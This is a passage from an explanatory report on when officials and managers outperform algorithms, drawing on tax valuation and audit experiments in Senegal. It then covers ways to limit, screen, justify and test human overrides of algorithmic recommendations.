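The assessors' values were also used to train the algorithms, so the comparison might favour the algorithms. If the assessors consistently overvalued houses near the sea, an algorithm trained on their work would do the same and look accurate. Knebelmann and colleagues tested the algorithms on properties left out of the training data, but this wouldn't reveal a mistake that the assessors made consistently. As a better check, the researchers retrained the algorithms on property values from their own surveys. These versions were less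 accurate but still beat the officials. Only one assessor valued each property, so the study can't show how often assessors would have disagreed.

The officials undervalued properties in general and expensive ones in particular, so their errors mostly favoured the rich. Under the tax code, owners of the most expensive fifth of properties should have paid 8.6% of the true rental value, but the officials' estimates implied only 1.7%. For the cheapest fifth, the estimates implied 3.8%, close to the 4.4% the code required. The algorithm that used the officials' records raised the rate for the most expensive fifth to 5.2%, and the simpler algorithm raised it to 6.6%.

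### What the officials got wrong, and where they did well

The simpler algorithm did better even though it had fitted the assessors' values less closely when the researchers built it. The other algorithm used more features of each house, but officials entered some of them wrongly, and the errors outweighed the benefit of the extra information. The child-protection hotline in Allegheny County had the opposite problem. Its algorithm used faulty data, while the workers could see the correct records.

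To test whether officials undervalued expensive houses in return for bribes, Knebelmann and colleagues showed them photographs of properties and asked them to estimate the values. Officials still undervalued the expensive properties, even though nobody could gain from their answers. In the field, the pattern was similar whether or not an official had met the owner. The undervaluation therefore seems to have come from a lack of knowledge rather than dishonesty.

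Officials also favored retired owners, although the tax code did not call for this. When the researchers described the owner of a property as retired, officials valued it 31% lower than when they saw the same photograph without that description. The retirees in the study had neither lower incomes nor cheaper properties, although people in Senegal tend to think of retirees as vulnerable. Differences between officials explained 34% of the variation in the errors.

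Officials still had an advantage on the cheapest fifth of properties, where they were less likely than the algorithm to set the value too high. They seem to have made better use of local information there. Their estimates compared more favourably with the algorithm's when they had met the owner or when the property had a tenant, perhaps because the owner or tenant could tell them the rent. Overvaluation also matters more to poor households, which may struggle to pay the bill.

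Knebelmann and colleagues therefore suggest that a government worried about overtaxing poor owners should let officials value the cheapest fifth of properties and use the simpler algorithm for the rest. The government would have to identify the cheapest properties before valuing them. It could use the algorithm's first estimate, but then officials would not value a poor family's house if the algorithm had badly overvalued it.

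### Why the two Senegalese experiments disagree

Both experiments involved the same tax administration, and the economist Bassirou Sarr was a researcher on both. Differences between countries or in the researchers' enthusiasm for algorithms are therefore unlikely to explain why inspectors chose audits better than an algorithm but officials valued houses less accurately than one.

One difference is skill. Knebelmann and colleagues describe the staff who chose the audits as highly skilled, and inspectors can draw on earlier audits. The officials in Dakar had to price houses in a city with few reliable price records, and the test with photographs suggests that they were bad at it. Knebelmann and colleagues also concluded that more training, more practice or stricter selection of staff would not have helped much.

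The algorithms also differed in the data used to build them. The one in Dakar used 4,916 valuations by assessors, so the researchers could estimate how much a larger building or a better location usually adds to the rent. The designers of the audit score had no reliable data on which firms cheat, so they chose warning signs that seemed sensible and gave firms points for them. Nobody could know how many points a low profit rate deserved, because it can be a sign of evasion or just a bad year.

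This can't be the whole explanation, because Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They cite limited data and the complexity of the task. A house's size and location are good predictors of its rent, but a firm that hides its sales well may leave few traces in any government record. IGC describes a related problem in India, where machine learning accurately identified "ghost firms" (sham businesses), but inspecting them didn't necessarily lead to more enforcement. The models had learned from signs of fraud that didn't quite match what officials could prove in law.

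The last difference is how much work remained after the algorithm ran. A predicted rent can go straight onto the tax roll, and the treasury, a separate agency, bills and collects the tax. But after a firm is selected for audit, an inspector still has to investigate it. In Senegal, the tax authority asked inspectors to audit firms that the algorithm had selected in place of their own choices, and many of those audits never took place.

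This kind of failure can probably happen even when staff are willing, though. In Peru, managers lost the right to assign cases, but the analysts who did the work wouldn't have chosen their own cases anyway. The algorithm still seems to have done worse than the managers, most likely because it ignored differences between analysts.

If someone can independently establish the right answer, as the assessors did in Dakar, an agency can find out fairly cheaply whether its officials are better than an algorithm. For tax audits, the closest equivalent is to audit some firms at random, including firms that would not be selected by either an inspector or a risk score. The plan for the Senegalese experiment included 202 short audits of this kind. Random audits take up inspectors' time on firms that may have done nothing wrong, but they also reveal evasion that both methods would have missed.

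## Arrangements between full discretion and full automation

An organisation that distrusts its staff's overrides can still allow them but limit their size or number, ask for reasons, screen them, or restrict them to certain cases or people. It can also change the algorithm's advice.

### Limiting the size of an adjustment

A company might let its planners adjust a sales forecast by up to 10%. The main benefit is that people may accept the algorithm more readily. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect model. People were more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so an employer may be able to win acceptance without giving up much control.

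The limit restricts good and bad adjustments alike. A planner who can change a forecast of 100 units by at most 10 can add or remove only 10 units of error. Under the same 10% limit, a manager could cut the village shop's order for 10,000 loaves only to 9,000. The company would need to let her stop an absurd order, even if she can't fine-tune it. Small adjustments can also make predictions slightly worse, as they did in Sele and Chugunova's experiment.

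### Limiting the number of overrides

An employer could instead give each manager a fixed number of overrides. The manager in the first invented example made 60 corrections and 140 reversals, for a net loss of 80 good decisions. If she were limited to 50 overrides and could not tell which were best, she would make about 15 corrections and 35 reversals, for a net loss of about 20. To do better than the model, she would have to use most of her overrides on cases the model got wrong. With 30 corrections and 20 reversals, she would make 10 more good decisions than the model.

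*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how a caseworker should use a limited number of overrides. In each decision it models, two households compete for one place, which by default goes to the worse-off household. The caseworker can override this if the other household would benefit more. The gain from an override, Δ, is the difference between the two benefits, or zero if the default already gives the place to the household that would benefit more.

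Let V(n, k) be the total benefit she can expect from n later decisions if she has k overrides left. Using one now leaves her with k − 1, so she should override only if:

Δ ≥ V(n, k) − V(n, k − 1)

With two decisions left and one override, the right-hand side is the average gain from the last decision. Suppose half of all decisions offer no gain, and the rest offer a gain of 5, 6 or 7 with equal probability. The average is 3, so she should use her override as soon as a decision offers any gain. If the possible gains are instead 1, 1 and 16, the average is still 3, but she should pass up a gain of 1 for the chance of a 16.

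Multiplying every gain by 100 would raise the threshold by the same factor and leave her choices unchanged. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of decisions and overrides across a broad family of distributions. How often an ideal caseworker overrides therefore depends on whether a few cases matter far more than the rest, not on the overall size of the gains.

The model assumes the manager can see exactly how much each override would gain. A limit on overrides won't help if she saves them for cases where she is most confident but wrong. It can also leave a good manager with no overrides in a real emergency.

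Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. No algorithm advised the caseworkers, and nobody limited their overrides. The researchers reconstructed a default afterwards by training a small decision tree to predict the usual placement from 34 facts about each household, and counted any other placement as an override.

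When about four more households had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would override the tree by choosing a shelter instead were 19% lower. The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41% lower in December than in October, when the federal fiscal year begins.

These patterns have simpler explanations than caseworkers rationing their overrides. Staff can place more people in transitional housing when places are free. Pokharel and colleagues also suggest that households that had waited over the weekend might be in worse shape by Monday. The records therefore don't show what would happen if an employer limited overrides.

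### Recording reasons and screening overrides

Asking managers to explain their overrides in writing leaves the decision with them but lets their employer check their reasons. When Boston's inspectors said they had overridden recommendations because of distance, for example, researchers could compare that explanation with the restaurants' locations.

Under Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank that uses its own models to rate borrowers must document when staff may override a rating and who approves it. It must also record the overrides and analyse how the affected loans perform, including the results for each person responsible. Banks are well placed to do this because they eventually learn whether a borrower repays, whatever the rating was, though they can't see how the applicants they rejected would have done.

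Having to justify an override may also discourage good ones. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models someone who minds a mistake more if she made it against advice. Suppose a manager thinks hiring a weak applicant and rejecting a good one are equally bad, so she should hire anyone with more than a 50% chance of doing well. If hiring a weak applicant feels twice as bad when the algorithm recommended rejection, she will require a chance above about 67%. She will then reject an applicant she rates at 60%, wasting her private information.

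This extra caution matters most in close cases and least when the manager is almost certain. A rule about written reasons might therefore deter doubtful overrides but not those in obvious broken-leg cases. Deterring them is a loss if she judges the odds accurately, as the model assumes, but it could be a gain if she is overconfident.

An employer can also check overrides before they take effect. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval for some of them, and Zalando's ranking of overrides by forecast profit separated better ones from worse ones. But this ranking relies on the same forecasts that the manager disagrees with. If she knows about a fashion trend that the model has missed, her override may look like a mistake. Screening is safest when it blocks only overrides so extreme that private information is unlikely to justify them.

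### Choosing the cases and the people

Some systems handle routine cases themselves and refer the rest to a person. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of research on combining people and machines, describes this as a conventional remedy for people's tendency to supervise a machine too much or too little. A manager who has fewer cases to review can give each one more attention.

However, the software has to identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Allegheny County's tool might well have failed to do so, because the false zeros in its data looked like ordinary figures. People may also defer to the software in the cases it refers to them. The survey cites a pilot study in which legal experts adopted a faulty system's recommendations even when these were based on irrelevant or random factors.

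An employer that knows where its staff do well can itself decide which recommendations they may overrule. The car-parts chain, for instance, could let buyers overrule the tool only on new parts, where their overrides raised profits. It learned this from a year-long experiment, and a company that guessed instead might allow overrides in the wrong cases.

Giving discretion to people with good records is harder. Some bail judges were consistently better than others, but a court would need years of cases to identify the better ones. New staff would have no record and couldn't build one if their employer blocked all their overrides.

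### Advice for someone who can ignore it

Developers usually try to make an algorithm as accurate as possible on its own, then give its output to a person. This often works badly. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that measured the performance of people, algorithms, and people assisted by algorithms. Assisted people did best in only 16 of them.

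McLaughlin and Spiess propose designing the advice around the decisions it can change. In an invented example, 100 applicants have the same test score, and 60 of them would do well. An ordinary algorithm would recommend hiring them all. Without that advice, a manager who interviewed them would hire 50, of whom 45 would do well. The recommendation could only change her decisions about the other 50, and following it would add 15 good hires and 35 bad ones. The algorithm should therefore give no advice about this group and make recommendations only for groups in which she tends to make mistakes.

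They tested the idea in an online game with 1,083 people, who each made hiring decisions about 25 invented applicants. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted but not the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. The algorithm used the type but not the role. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of those in sales and 40% in communications. Decisions based on the role alone or the type alone would, at best, have been right 76% of the time.

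The most accurate algorithm recommended hiring type E because at least half of these applicants were good. The share was that high only because the group included engineers, whom a sensible participant would hire anyway. A "complementary" algorithm left the engineers out of the calculation and recommended rejecting type E. Two "triage" versions gave no advice on types B and C, so participants had to rely on the role.

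| Advice | Recommended hiring | Recommended rejecting | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 69.5% |
| Most accurate algorithm | B, C, D, E | A | 76.2% |
| Complementary | B, C, D | A, E | 81.6% |
| Triage | D, E | A | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | D | A, E | 80.1% |

Participants who received complementary advice departed from it in 26% of their decisions, compared with 20% for those advised by the most accurate algorithm. They still did better, because they often rightly hired engineers whom the algorithm had recommended rejecting. But they fell well short of a fully rational participant, who would have made only one mistake in 25 decisions with the complementary triage advice.

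Conditions in the game favoured this approach. Participants could consult a chart of good and bad applicants and an explanation of their algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess also excluded about 35% of the people who started the survey, because they failed an initial comprehension test. Of the 961 who then received advice, 376 incorrectly answered a question about their own algorithm, and the results for this group were mostly inconclusive.

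In practice, a designer would have to use past decisions to learn where managers go wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess show that a cautious designer should have the algorithm recommend hiring only for groups in which the applicants a manager rejects would, on average, be worth hiring. It should recommend rejection only for groups in which the applicants a manager hires are, on average, not worth hiring, and otherwise make no recommendation. This assumes that people are at least as likely to take advice when their own judgment is wrong as when it is right. Employers can't assume this, because Sele and Chugunova's participants were slightly more likely to accept the worst predictions than the others. The designer also needs to know how rejected applicants would have performed, and most employers don't have that information.

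### Showing the model's uncertainty

An employer could show a range instead of a single score, or add a warning when a prediction is uncertain. Staff might then focus their overrides on the least reliable recommendations.

The college admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues is relevant to this idea but didn't test it. Officers saw only one of the two models' scores, with no sign that the other might differ. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment ruled out effects larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect of that size would increase their chances by roughly a quarter.

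Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officers gave the score little weight or used it while allowing for its imprecision. In either case, a warning about the score's uncertainty would probably change little, because the officers would either be mostly ignoring the score or have already largely taken its uncertainty into account.

The models' predictions differed most for applicants in the middle of the range, who were also the hardest for people to judge. Showing staff this uncertainty could therefore make decisions worse if they treat it as permission to override, because a model's prediction may still be more accurate than their own judgment in hard cases.

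### Why an organisation may never learn who was right

Most of these arrangements work better if the employer knows which overrides corrected errors. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) show how a conscientious person can supervise a machine indefinitely without learning this. Their business school, ESMT Berlin (2023), explains that repeated overrides therefore need not come from an inherent mistrust of machines.

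In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, a doctor decides whether to biopsy each patient. She has her own opinion and a machine's recommendation, and she doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is. She updates her view of it only after a biopsy, because otherwise she never learns whether the patient was ill. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this "verification bias".

Suppose a better machine flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and a worse machine flags 80% and 20%. If a doctor biopsies a flagged patient who turns out to be ill, the odds that she has the better machine rise by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If the patient is healthy, the odds halve, because the worse machine flags healthy patients twice as often.

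Now suppose she does have the better machine and 20% of patients are ill. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 180 ill people and 80 healthy ones, a ratio of nine to four. While she follows its advice, every nine successes raise the odds by a factor of about 2.9, but the four false alarms that accompany them divide the odds by 16. Her trust in the machine collapses even though it is better than she is, because much of its advantage comes from sparing healthy patients a biopsy, and she never checks those patients.

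Once the doctor loses trust in the machine, she goes back to biopsying the patients she herself suspects are ill. Some of these biopsies show that patients the machine had cleared are healthy, so her trust recovers and the cycle starts again. In this example, the cycle continues forever if no more than about 40% of patients are ill.

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor may come to trust a machine permanently even though it is worse than she is. This can happen when more than about 60% of patients are ill. Most of the patients the machine flags are then ill, and she doesn't discover those it misses because she doesn't biopsy them.

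The doctor could learn more by also considering how often the machine flags anyone, since the worse machine flags more healthy people. In the model, however, she learns only from biopsies. This assumption is strong for a hospital with a statistics department but reasonable for a busy manager who remembers only the cases she followed up.

### Upholding some recommendations at random

The most direct way to find out whether managers are correcting the model's errors or reversing good advice is to carry out some of the recommendations they rejected. The employer has to choose these at random, because managers might pick the ones they were least sure about rejecting.

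In the second invented example, the inspector added 80 restaurants, 24 of which had serious violations, and skipped 120 that the model had flagged. Her override precision could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 72%.

Suppose her department inspects a random 40 of the 120 she skipped and finds serious violations at 10. Then about 30 of the 120 probably had them, and the other 90 skips were corrections. With the 24 successful additions, an estimated 114 of her 200 overrides were corrections, or 57%. Allowing for the small sample, her precision is probably between 50% and 64%. If the stakes are equal, her overrides are probably worth keeping, although they might do as much harm as good.

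In these 40 cases, the test undid 30 corrections and prevented 10 reversals, a net loss of 20 good decisions. If 30 of the 40 restaurants had been dangerous, the test would have produced a net gain of 20. The test therefore does the most harm when overrides are good, and it can be worthwhile when they are bad. It also uses 40 visits that inspectors could have made elsewhere.

The car-parts chain and Zalando could run such tests because a wrong decision cost them only money. A child-protection agency couldn't randomly skip investigations that a worker thought necessary. It might, however, investigate a random sample of the reports that the model rated as risky and a worker rejected. That would reveal some of the children the worker had missed, but it would subject other families to needless investigations.
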